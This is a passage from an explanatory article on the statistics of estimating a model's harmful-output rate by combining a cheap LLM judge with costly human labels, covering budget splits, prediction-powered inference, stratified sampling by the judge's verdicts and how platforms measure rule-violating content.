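| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 10,409 | 896 | 0.32 points | 47% |
| 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.70 | 13,296 | 867 | 0.28 points | 60% |

Removing all the judge's misses would barely reduce the variance, but cutting its false alarms by 90% would reduce it by more than half. Even then, the evaluator should spend $4,335 of the $5,000 on human raters.

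The exact split matters little near the optimum. With the original judge, buying 900 labels and 10,000 judge grades raises the variance by less than 3%. But splitting the budget evenly, which buys 500 labels and 50,000 judge grades, gives a standard error of 0.55 points, worse than not using the judge.

### When the judge isn't worth buying

Putting the best split back into the variance formula shows how the mixture compares with human labels alone:

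variance of mixture / variance of human labels alone = (√(1 − K) + √(K × j/h))²

The mixture is better when this ratio is below 1, which happens when K is greater than 4r/(1 + r)², where r is the price ratio j/h. At a price ratio of 1 to 100, K has to exceed about 0.04. The judge in the running example has a K well above that at a 2% harm rate, but its K falls as harm becomes rarer and is below 0.04 when the rate is under about 0.27%, or 1 output in 370. Below that rate, the evaluator should spend the whole budget on human raters. The judge that Lin and colleagues checked has a K of 0.11 at a 2% rate, so using it would lower the variance, but only by about 4%.

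At a 2% rate, the judge in the running example is worth using if it costs less than $0.32 per output. The limit was $1.13 when the evaluator knew the judge's error rates.

Making the judge cheaper lowers the variance only up to a point. If judge grades cost nothing, the second square root disappears and the ratio falls to 1 − K. With a K of 0.23, a free judge would still leave 77% of the human-only variance, for a standard error of 0.39 points. A judge that costs $0.05 per grade already provides most of that reduction in variance.

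Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same variance formula in the other direction, to find how many human reviews a study needs to reach a chosen precision. Kim starts from n\*, the number of human labels that would give that precision without a judge, and looks for pairs of m and N that satisfy

1/n\* = (1 − K)/m + K/N

For a target of n\* = 200 labels and K = 0.70, grading 2,000 outputs with the judge reduces the number of human labels needed to 65. Grading more outputs with the judge can't reduce it below (1 − K) × n\*, which is 60 here.

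Adding judge grades reduces the need for human labels much less when K is low. In another of Kim's examples, where the target is 100 labels, doubling the number of judge grades from 200 to 400 cuts the human labels needed from 33 to 25 if K is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if K is 0.1.

Kim doesn't include prices, but the square-root rule gives the cheapest combination of human labels and judge grades for a given precision. In the running example, matching the precision of 1,000 human labels would take 815 human labels and 4,412 judge grades, which would cost about $4,300 instead of $5,000.

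The formula needs a value for K, which Kim takes from a pilot study.

### Adding a second judge

An evaluator might also consider adding a stronger judge that costs more than the first but less than a human rater. Erdem works out this three-phase design for crop surveys, using cheap satellite images, more expensive aerial photographs, and field visits, whose results are taken as correct. The cheapest method is used on every unit in the sample, the second on a random subset of those units, and the most accurate on a random subset of that subset.

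In one of Erdem's examples, the second method costs 10 times as much as the cheapest, and the accurate one costs 50 times as much as the cheapest. When the cheapest method has a K of 0.39, the best three-phase design has 12% less variance than the best two-phase design without the second method. In another example with the same prices, the cheapest method has a K of 0.17, and adding the second method raises the variance by 6%, so the money is better spent on accurate measurements. Both calculations assume that the two imperfect methods err independently.

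### Three ways to correct the judge

The saving of 14% depends on how the evaluator combines the grades and labels. One option is the Rogan–Gladen correction from earlier, with the sensitivity and specificity estimated from the labelled outputs. Another is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which starts from the average judge grade and corrects it by the average difference between judge and human on the labelled outputs:

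PPI estimate = flagged rate on unlabelled outputs − (flagged rate − harmful rate on labelled outputs)

A tuned version of PPI starts from the human labels instead and gives the judge an adjustable weight, w:

tuned estimate = harmful rate on labelled outputs + w × (flagged rate on unlabelled outputs − flagged rate on labelled outputs)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. To see why an intermediate weight works better, suppose the labelled sample happens to contain a larger share of flagged outputs than the rest. It probably also contains slightly too many harmful ones, so the estimate should come down, but by much less than the difference in flags, since most flags are false alarms. In the running example the best weight is 0.22, so ordinary PPI overcorrects by a factor of more than four.

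The next table applies variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to the design with 5,134 judge grades and 949 human labels.

| Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.95 points |
| PPI | 0.81 points |
| Human labels only (the same 949) | 0.45 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.41 points |

Both Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are much worse than ignoring the judge's grades. Rogan–Gladen does badly because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. About 19 of the 949 labelled outputs are harmful, which alone gives a decent estimate of the rate, but the correction doesn't use that count directly. It relies on a specificity estimated from about 930 harmless outputs, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Even at the split that suits Rogan–Gladen best, the standard error of its estimate barely improves, to 0.92 points.

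The ranking of the three corrections holds beyond this example. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples tuned PPI has the lowest possible variance, ordinary PPI has more, and Rogan–Gladen has the most, except when the judge is perfect. A single weight is enough to reach the lowest variance because the best prediction of the human label takes only two values, one for flagged outputs and one for passed ones, and a straight line can always go through two points. With the best weight, tuned PPI is equivalent in large samples to the two-phase estimate.

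In simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which human raters labelled between 20 and 200, Chen and colleagues found that intervals from tuned PPI were typically 35–55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI. The lowest true rate in these simulations was 10%, so they don't show how reliable the intervals are when a labelled sample contains only a few harmful outputs.

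Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They took three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair, and used the human votes on a random tenth of the comparisons as labels. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate had an average width of 0.27–0.30 with tuned PPI, 0.35–0.44 with ordinary PPI and 0.76–0.96 with Rogan–Gladen.

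Tuned PPI looks good in that comparison, but Chen and colleagues leave out the obvious alternative of using the human labels alone. A tenth of the votes is between 41 and 49 labels, which would give a standard 90% interval about 0.23–0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. Their published error rates imply a K of between 0.02 and 0.22, which would narrow an interval by at most 12% even with unlimited judge grades. With so few labels, the uncertainty in the tuning could easily cancel a gain of that size.

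### When Rogan–Gladen beats human labels

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction and ask when it gives a lower variance than spending the same labels on a direct estimate. They assume that judge grades are free and unlimited. For large samples, Lee and colleagues find that the corrected judge wins when

rate × (1 − rate) ≥ B / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where B is again the variance that comes from the judge's errors. Multiplying both sides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² turns this into A ≥ B. Since K is A/(A + B), the condition is simply that K is at least one half.

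This condition is hard to meet when harm is rare. If 2% of outputs are harmful and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity must be at least 0.986. At the same rate, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least 0.981. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both below 0.854 can't meet the condition at any harmful-output rate.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B, an older open model, and other models. None met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where judging appears to be easier.

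A judge that fails this test can still be useful, because the threshold of one half applies only to Rogan–Gladen. If judge grades are free and the samples are large, tuned PPI improves on human labels whenever K is above zero. At the prices in the running example, K must exceed 0.04. Lee and colleagues accept Rogan–Gladen's higher variance because the method remains valid if the labelled outputs come from a population with a different harmful-output rate, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

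They also show how to divide the labels between harmful and harmless outputs, for an evaluator who can choose. Their approximate rule is

harmless labels / harmful labels = (1/flagged rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

In the running example, this rule gives about 10 harmless labels for each harmful one. But the rule assumes that the judge is nearly perfect, so that the flagged rate is close to the true rate, and here the flagged rate is more than three times the true rate. Minimizing the variance directly gives a ratio of about 36 to 1. A random sample has 49 to 1, which is nearly as good, so an evaluator gains very little by collecting extra harmful examples to measure the judge's sensitivity.

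### A rule that sends every output to human raters

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same budget problem for PPI without a tuned weight. The judge grades every output, and a human rater labels each one with probability π. For each output, the evaluator starts with the judge's grade and, if there is a human label, adds the human label minus the judge's grade, divided by π. Dividing by π makes up for the outputs without human labels, so the average over all outputs is an unbiased estimate of the rate.

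Their Proposition 1 gives the best fixed value of π. Write V for the variance of the human labels and E for the judge's mean squared error, which for yes/no grades is just the share of outputs on which judge and human disagree. Then

π = √[j/h × E/(V − E)] if E < V × h/(h + j), and π = 1 otherwise

In the running example, V is 0.0196. The judge is wrong on 5.1% of outputs, so E is 0.051, far above the threshold of 0.0194. Under the rule, human raters therefore grade every output, and the judge's grades cancel out of the estimate.

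But the tuned estimator can extract a 14% saving from the same judge. The rule fails to find it because it counts each flag as a whole harmful output, when only 27% of flagged outputs are harmful. The evaluator could first replace each verdict with the probability that the output is harmful: 0.27 for a flag and 0.002 for a pass. The mean squared error then falls to V × (1 − K), or 0.015, which is below the threshold. Substituting it into Proposition 1 gives

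π = √[j/h × (1 − K)/K]

which is the square-root rule again, with 18.5% of outputs going to human raters.

When false alarms are rare, the untuned rule works reasonably well. With a specificity of 0.995, E is 0.0069 and human raters label 7.4% of outputs under the rule, close to the 6.5% that is best for the tuned estimator. The variance is 55% lower than with human raters alone, compared with 60% lower for tuned PPI. Angelopoulos and colleagues also let π vary from one output to the next, so that human raters see more of the difficult ones.

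### The most a judge can save

If judge grades are free, the variance of tuned PPI is 1 − K times the variance from human labels alone, so each human label adds as much precision as 1/(1 − K) labels would without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can do better when the labels are a random sample and the estimator uses only the verdicts and labels. The limit, 1/(1 − K), is 1.29 in the running example and 3.35 with a specificity of 0.995.

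Their main theorem shows that K is at most one half if the judge agrees with human raters on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model gives a safe answer. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels required.

If the judge agrees with the raters no more often than the model's outputs are safe, it disagrees with them at least as often as the outputs are harmful. Disagreements are false alarms plus misses, and harmful outputs are hits plus misses, so there are at least as many false alarms as hits, and at least half of the judge's flags are wrong. When harm is rare, K is roughly precision times sensitivity, so with a precision of one half or less it can't be much above one half. The exact upper limit is (½ − rate)/(1 − rate), which is 0.49 when the harm rate is 2%.

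The judge in the running example agrees with human raters on 94.9% of outputs, which is below the 98% on which the model is safe, so the theorem applies. If the judge's specificity were 0.995, agreement would rise to 99.3% and the theorem's limit would no longer apply. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit for such cases, which is 2/ε when the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the evaluated model. The judge with the higher specificity makes about a third as many, so its limit is 5.8, well above the 3.35 it could achieve.

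Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for several combinations of judge and model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. The saving was below a factor of two, and often well below, except when leading models of the time judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model.

A judge that outputs a confidence score can do somewhat better than one that outputs only yes or no. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama-3.1-405B assigned to each answer, the saving increased for every model they tested. It slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama-3-70B, which is 5 percentage points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Chen and colleagues note that the relation between such scores and human labels may be curved, in which case a single weight does not give the lowest variance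 and the evaluator should fit a curve to the labelled outputs.

These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and judges have improved since. But the theorem's limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it can still apply to better judges if the models also become safer. For a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 tries, the judge would have to agree with human raters on more than 99.9% of outputs to reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

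## Which outputs should the human raters see?

A random sample is a poor use of the raters' time when harm is rare. In the best random plan, only 64 of the 949 human labels (7%) go to flagged outputs, but those outputs account for 87% of the variance that the judge's verdicts leave unexplained.

The evaluator can instead label flagged outputs more often than passed ones and then weight each group by its true size. For the same $5,000, this reduces the standard error from 0.41 to 0.25 percentage points.

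### Neyman's rule

An evaluator can split the outputs into two strata, those the automated judge flagged and those it passed, and have the raters label a random sample from each. If W is a stratum's share of all outputs, S is the standard deviation of the human labels within it, and m is the number of labels it receives, then the stratum adds W²S²/m to the variance of the estimated harmful-output rate. One more label lowers that amount by about W²S²/m². The best split of labels makes this reduction equal in both strata, so m has to be proportional to W × S.

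This is Neyman's rule, which dates from 1934. It gives each stratum samples in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, S (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). For yes/no labels, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the harmful share of the stratum. The division of money between Karnataka's districts followed the same logic.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs (W) | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Harmful share | 27% | 0.21% |
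| Standard deviation (S) | 0.443 | 0.046 |
| W × S | 0.0297 | 0.0432 |
| Share of labels | 41% | 59% |

The evaluator also has to decide how many judge grades to buy. With labels divided by Neyman's rule, the variance is

variance = rate × (1 − rate) × K/N + (sum of W × S)²/m

and the same argument that led to the square-root rule gives

m/N = √[(sum of W × S)² / (rate × (1 − rate) × K) × j/h]

In the running example this is 0.109. The budget then buys about 8,380 judge grades ($419) and 916 human labels ($4,580). The judge flags about 561 outputs, and the raters see 373 of them, along with 543 of the 7,819 that it passed. If they find 100 harmful outputs among the flagged ones and one among the passed ones, the estimate is

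0.067 × (100/373) + 0.933 × (1/543) = 0.0180 + 0.0017 = 0.020

Reaching the same standard error without a judge would take about 3,100 human labels and cost $15,500.

The exact split of labels between flagged and passed outputs matters little. With the same numbers of grades and labels, giving half the labels to flagged outputs raises the standard error to only 0.26 points. Labelling all 561 flagged outputs and using the remaining labels on passed ones raises it to 0.27. This simple plan suits an evaluator who has only a vague idea of the judge's accuracy.

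Using the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs humans label also changes which kind of judge is most useful. The table compares three judges at the same prices and the same 2% rate.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Standard error, random labels | Standard error, Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.41 points | 0.25 points |
| 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.28 points | 0.21 points |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.40 points | 0.16 points |

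When the outputs for human labeling were chosen at random, it was much better to reduce the judge's false alarms than its misses. Under Neyman's rule, it is better to reduce misses. Raters can correct the false alarms with few labels because all of them are in the small flagged group, whereas the misses are scattered among thousands of harmless outputs.

### When the raters find one miss or none

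The standard error of 0.25 points comes from a large-sample formula, but the raters find few misses. The 543 passed outputs they label contain 1.2 harmful ones on average, and none in 31% of runs. Each miss the raters find adds 0.17 points to the estimate.

If the human raters find no harmful outputs among the passed outputs they check, the usual formula treats the harmful share of passed outputs as zero, with no uncertainty. The evaluator then reports a harmful rate of about 1.8%, with a 95% interval from 1.5% to 2.1%. Over all runs, the upper end of this normal interval falls below the true rate about 7% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

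Even with 543 harmless labels, the judge may still be passing some harmful outputs. If raters label none of n passed outputs harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share of passed outputs is about 3/n, or 0.55% here. At that limit, the missed outputs would add 0.5 percentage points to the harmful-output rate, and the judge's sensitivity would be only 78%.

Facebook has the same problem with rare violations of its rules. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe the intervals that the company uses. They sort posts into buckets by a classifier's score and describe the violating share of each bucket with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. Its two parameters are

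a + number of violating labels, and a + number of harmless labels

where a is 1 divided by the number of buckets. The small addition keeps the uncertainty above zero even in a bucket with no violations. They then weight each bucket's share by the bucket's size and add the results.

With two strata, a is ½. If the raters find 100 harmful outputs among 373 flagged ones and none among 543 passed ones, the interval, which also allows for sampling error in the flagged rate, runs from 1.5% to 2.3%. Its upper end is slightly conservative, since it is too low in only about 1% of runs.

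Bootstrapping, a common alternative, draws many new samples from the labelled data and measures how much the estimate varies across them. It does not solve this problem, because if the labelled data contain no misses, neither will the samples. In simulations by Torabi and colleagues with a violation rate of 3 in 10,000, bootstrapping usually gave upper limits that were too low, while the Beta intervals were about right with more than 20,000 labels. At a higher rate of 26 in 10,000, where the link between score and violation was more complicated, the Beta intervals needed 50,000 labels and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000.

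Even a good interval can't make up for a lack of labeled outputs that the judge wrongly passed. Suppose the true harmful-output rate is 0.1%. At that rate, the judge in the running example wasn't worth buying when the raters labeled a random sample of outputs. If the raters instead label every flagged output and about 8% of passed ones, the formula predicts a variance 71% lower than human labels alone would give. But the roughly 570 passed outputs they label would include a harmful one in only about one run in 17. If they find none, the upper limit on missed harm would be 0.5% of all outputs, five times the true harmful-output rate.

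### Labelling only the flagged outputs

Human raters should see some of the outputs the judge passed, even though nearly all of them are harmless. Labels on flagged outputs measure only the judge's precision. In the running example, 27% of flags are correct, so at least 1.8% of outputs are harmful, but those labels can't show how many harmful outputs the judge passed.

A very different judge and model could produce the same data. If 4% of outputs were harmful and the judge had a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.949, it would still flag 6.7% of outputs, and 27% of its flags would be correct. Raters could not distinguish the two cases by labeling only flagged outputs, however many they labeled.

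Epidemiologists call the resulting error verification bias. When doctors give the accurate test mostly to patients who were positive on the screening test, the screening test looks more sensitive than it is. In the running example, the 916 labelled outputs include about 100 hits and one miss, so the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 99% if calculated from these outputs alone. Its specificity would appear to be only 66%, because the sample contains so many false alarms.

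Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. When the choice of which outputs to label depends only on the judge's verdict, the correction amounts to dividing each count by the share of its group that the raters labeled. The raters label 67% of flagged outputs and 7% of passed ones, so 100 hits correspond to about 151, and an average of 1.16 misses corresponds to about 17. The sensitivity is then 151/168, or 0.90, and the same calculation restores the specificity to 0.95. An evaluator who mainly wanted to measure the judge's sensitivity would do best to give flagged outputs only about 7% of the labels and use the rest to look for misses among passed outputs.

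Content moderation has the same gap between what is easy to measure and what matters. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tests a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% are toxic. The filter classifies nearly 95% of comments correctly, and 58% of the comments it removes are toxic, but it finds only a third of the toxic comments.

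Estimating that third requires people to label comments that the filter left up, 4.1% of which are toxic. A random sample would need about 2,250 labels to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value. Wei and colleagues group these comments by a separate classifier's score and sample each group at a different rate, which saves up to half the labels. Because people decide which comments count as toxic, a poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it.

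### A labelling probability for every output

Many judges give a score rather than a plain yes or no, and some prompts are harder to grade than others. The evaluator can then set a separate probability, π(x), that a human labels each output x. Angelopoulos and colleagues work out the best π(x) in their Proposition 2.

The estimate is the same as before, except that the evaluator now divides each human–judge difference by that output's own π(x). An output with a 7% chance of a human label gets one about one time in 14, and its difference is then multiplied by about 14. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any choice of nonzero probabilities.

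Let u(x) be the judge's expected squared error on outputs like x, and let V again be the variance of the human labels. With T outputs, the variance of the estimate is

[V − average of u(x) + average of u(x)/π(x)] / T

and the cost is

T × [j + h × average of π(x)]

For a fixed budget, the best probabilities minimize the product of the two brackets. Setting its derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero gives

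π(x)² = u(x) × [j/h + average of π(x)] / [V − average of u(x) + average of u(x)/π(x)]

Everything after u(x) is the same for every output, so π(x) must be proportional to the square root of u(x). Substituting this back into the equation gives

π(x) = √[j/h × u(x) / (V − average of u(x))]

A probability can't exceed 1, so human raters see every output with an expected error above some threshold. For the rest, the rule becomes

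π(x) = √[u(x) × (j/h + share of outputs above the threshold) / (V − part of the average error from outputs below it)]

The best threshold has no closed formula, but a computer can find it by trying a range of values.

If the evaluator replaces the judge's verdicts with the earlier probabilities of harm, 0.27 for a flag and 0.002 for a pass, the expected errors are 0.196 and 0.0021. Under the formula, human raters then see 67% of flagged outputs and 7% of passed ones, the same shares as under Neyman's rule. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes such square-root probabilities as the continuous version of that rule. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents GLIDE, a software library that supports both methods and can either divide labels between strata or set a probability for each output.

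Proposition 2 also applies to the judge's raw verdicts, for which the best single labelling probability was 1. When the probability can depend on the verdict, raters see all flagged outputs and only 9.7% of passed ones. Their labels replace every flag, so the judge's false alarms no longer affect the estimate. This plan uses about 5,975 judge grades and 940 labels, and again has a standard error of 0.25 points.

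Angelopoulos and colleagues test the rule on simulated data in which they know the judge's expected error on every item. With numerical ratings, the rule's advantage over using human labels alone shrinks as the judge's average error grows, and disappears when that error is large compared with the variance of the human ratings. Its advantage over a fixed labelling probability depends on how much the expected error differs between items, and the two methods are identical when every item has the same expected error.

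For yes/no labels the possible gain is smaller, because a judge's squared error on any item is either 0 or 1. If the judge is wrong on a share E of outputs, the variance of its expected error across outputs can't exceed E × (1 − E), so an accurate judge leaves little variation to use in choosing outputs for human raters. The gain is largest when it's possible to predict exactly which outputs the judge will get wrong. Human raters then label only those outputs, and for a given budget the variance of the estimate falls to about E times what it would be with human raters alone, plus a little for the judge's fees.

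For the judge in the running example, E is 0.051, and the variance would fall to about 6% of the human-only value if the evaluator knew exactly where the judge was wrong. That isn't achievable in practice, because an evaluator who knew this could reverse the wrong verdicts and would need no raters. The actual plan reduces the variance to 32% of the human-only value, because the evaluator doesn't know which flags are false.

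### When a confident judge is wrong

All these plans assign few human labels to outputs that the judge seems confident about. If the judge is wrong about those outputs more often than the evaluator believes, they have to estimate a large number of errors from a small number of labels.

Suppose the evaluator thinks that one in 10,000 passed outputs is harmful, when the true figure is about one in 470. Raters would then see only 1.5% of passed outputs, or about 200. The evaluator would expect a standard error of 0.15 percentage points, but the actual standard error would be 0.33, larger than under the correct plan. In about 65% of runs, the raters would find no missed harm, and the estimate would come out near 1.8%. In the other runs, each missed harmful output they found would add nearly half a percentage point. The estimate would still be correct on average over many runs, but an evaluator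 usually does only one run and could be far from that average.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for yes/no labels, the variance per output exceeds that of the best plan by no more than the average increase in 1/π(x), where π(x) is the probability that a human labels output x. Setting this probability too high therefore wastes some money, but setting it close to zero can increase the variance enormously. A minimum labelling probability for every output limits that risk at little cost.

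*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic scorer to decide which answers people should check for whether the cited evidence supports them. The study covers 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each. It divides the answers into ten groups by score and compares two ways of distributing 250 labels. The first gives each group labels in proportion to its size, and the second applies Neyman's rule, using the scorer's confidence to estimate each group's standard deviation.

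Neyman's rule reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, in one case by half. For another system it raised the error by 72%. The scorer gave answers in the top group probabilities close to 1 of being supported by the evidence, so the rule cut the number of labels there from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. When Liu and colleagues made the scores more extreme, for example by turning a probability of 0.80 into 0.94, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests, some of which used comparisons of chatbot answers. Making the scores less extreme reduced the error in 20.

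One recommendation is to start by allocating labels in proportion to group size. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), a study of image-recognition models, also finds that Neyman's rule sometimes does worse than the baseline, while proportional labelling misses the largest gains from Neyman's rule.

That advice is too cautious for rare harms. In the tests on chatbot comparisons, human verdicts varied a lot in most groups, so reallocating labels could achieve little. For one set of comparisons, even perfect knowledge of the standard deviations would have reduced the error by only 11%. In the running example, by contrast, human labels vary almost ten times as much among flagged outputs as among passed ones, and proportional labelling would bring the standard error back to 0.41 points. A moderate shift towards flagged outputs is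 a better compromise. Giving them just 20% of the labels lowers the standard error to 0.28 points and leaves more than 700 labels for finding harmful outputs that the judge passed.

### How platforms measure violating content

Social media companies have long used sampling to measure rare violations. Facebook (2019) compares its method to monitoring air pollution. The company samples content that people have seen and labels it to find how much breaks the rules. The result, which it calls prevalence, is a share of views rather than posts, so each violating post counts in proportion to its views.

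Facebook also publishes the share of removed content that it found before any user reported it. For hate speech this was over 97% in 2021, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the figure doesn't show what the company missed. Its parent company, Meta, has since added another measure, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). This doesn't show what Meta missed either, because it comes from content that Meta had already acted on.

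To measure prevalence, Meta has at least two people review each sampled item and a third settle any disagreement, according to its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). Meta estimated that hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook in late 2021. Terrorist propaganda was too rare to estimate as a range, so the company reported only an upper limit of 0.05%.

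Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses risk scores to choose its sample. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that an item's chance of selection each day is proportional to

views × (risk score^γ + a small constant)

The constant gives every viewed item some chance of selection, and the exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favors risky items. Dividing by the selection probabilities removes the resulting bias from the estimate. With γ = 1, samples in three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

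In a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few violations with low scores had very large weights. The square-root rule explains why the best value was near 2. When the score is low, an item's chance of being a violation in the simulated data grows roughly as the score to the power 4.5, so the square root of that chance grows roughly as the score to the power 2.25.

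Dobi and colleagues also made the risk score less accurate to imitate an outdated classifier. The interval became up to 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

At Pinterest, unlike in the running example, a language model provides the final labels for the whole sample, and humans check only a random part of it. Careful sampling doesn't correct the language model's mistakes. With a violation rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half of the apparent violations false. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The judge in the running example is far past that point, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a measured rate of 6.7%.

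In March 2026, Meta also announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports. The measured share of Instagram views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity had just risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained its human reviewers and organized their work.

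## How does the quantity being estimated change the best split?

All the plans so far estimate the overall harmful-output rate. An evaluator who wants to estimate a different quantity with the same $5,000 should usually divide the money differently, because a design optimal for one quantity can be poor for another.

Group testing, where a laboratory runs one test on a mixture of several people's samples, is a clean example. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal group testing designs for estimating prevalence with uncertain testing errors*, work out the best pool sizes when nobody knows the test's sensitivity or specificity. A pool of x people tests positive with probability

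sensitivity − (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (1 − rate)ˣ

When x = 1, this is the flagged-rate formula. Their example uses an infection rate of 7%, a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.96, all taken from a chlamydia study. The laboratory can run 3,000 tests on pools of up to 61 people.

| Aim | Tests on 1 person | Tests on 16 or 17 people | Tests on 61 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection rate, sensitivity and specificity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
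| Infection rate only | 393 | 1,884 | 723 |

Most single people are uninfected, so testing them mainly gives information about specificity. About 99% of the largest pools contain an infected person, so testing them mainly gives information about sensitivity. Medium-sized pools have a good chance of containing an infected person and a good chance of not containing one, so they give the most information about the infection rate. A surveyor who only wants that rate still needs some tests of single people and of the largest pools, but fewer.

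Statisticians call the first design D-optimal because it minimizes the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix, a measure of their joint uncertainty. The second is D<sub>s</sub>-optimal, which here is the same as c-optimal with all the weight on the infection rate. By Huang and colleagues' efficiency figures, estimating the infection rate alone would take about 43% more tests with the first design than with the second. Estimating all three quantities would take about 22% more tests with the second design than with the first.

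### Separate rates for each kind of prompt

Suppose again that 90% of prompts are ordinary, with a harmful-output rate of 0.5%, and 10% are sensitive, with a rate of 15.5%. The evaluator can choose how much to spend on each category. If spending one dollar on a category, using the judge and Neyman's rule, would give an estimate with variance a, then spending C dollars gives a variance of a/C.

For the overall rate, the best spending on each category is proportional to its share of prompts times √a, as it was for Karnataka's districts. If the evaluator wants a separate rate for each category and minimizes the sum of the two variances, spending is proportional to √a alone. Minimizing the larger of the two variances requires making them equal, so spending is proportional to a itself.

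In design theory, these last two aims are called A-optimality, which targets average precision, and E-optimality, which guards against estimating any quantity poorly. *Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments* applies both to pool sizes.

| Aim | Budget for sensitive prompts | Standard error, ordinary | Standard error, sensitive | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
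| Overall rate | 38% | 0.16 points | 1.11 points | 0.18 points |
| Smallest sum of variances | 85% | 0.31 points | 0.75 points | 0.29 points |
| Smallest worst variance | 97% | 0.70 points | 0.70 points | 0.63 points |
| Smallest worst relative error | 3% | 0.12 points | 3.84 points | 0.40 points |

The third plan is nearly useless for ordinary prompts, even though it looks fair, because their standard error is larger than their rate. Measuring each standard error as a fraction of the category's own rate, as in the last row, reverses the allocation and gives both categories a relative error of 25%. So the instruction to "protect the worst category" is incomplete until the evaluator specifies whether the error is in percentage points or relative to the rate.

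All these figures come from large-sample formulas, but under every plan in the table, the raters would usually find no missed harm among ordinary prompts. The intervals for that category would therefore need a correction like the one Facebook uses.

### Weighting harms by severity

Counting harmful outputs gives a rude remark the same weight as instructions for a weapon. An evaluator might instead give each output a severity score and estimate the average. Suppose 1.8% of outputs are mildly harmful, 0.2% are severely harmful, and one severe output counts as much as ten mild ones. The weighted rate is 1.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 3.8 per 100 outputs. Severe outputs contribute about half of that total but about nine tenths of the variance in scores.

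If the judge catches 90% of both kinds, the best split barely changes, with 43% of labels going to flagged outputs instead of 41%. The estimate of the weighted rate is much less precise, though. Its standard error is 0.84, or 22% of the rate, compared with 13% for the plain rate. Matching the plain rate's relative precision would take about three times the budget.

The best split changes a lot if the judge is worse at spotting severe harm than mild harm. Suppose it catches 60% of severe outputs and 93% of mild ones, which leaves its overall sensitivity at 0.90. Only 25% of the labels should then go to flagged outputs, and the standard error rises to 1.19. Raters would check about 730 outputs that the judge had passed, and in more than half of runs they would find no severe ones among them. Each severe output they did find would add 1.3 to an estimate that should be 3.8.

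An evaluator who plans to report a severity-weighted rate should therefore find out how often the judge misses severe outputs. Those errors matter most for this rate, and a judge with high overall sensitivity can still make many of them.

### Comparing two models

Sometimes the evaluator only wants to know how much safer one model is than another. If the judge has the same error rates on both, then

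difference in flagged rates = difference in true rates × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

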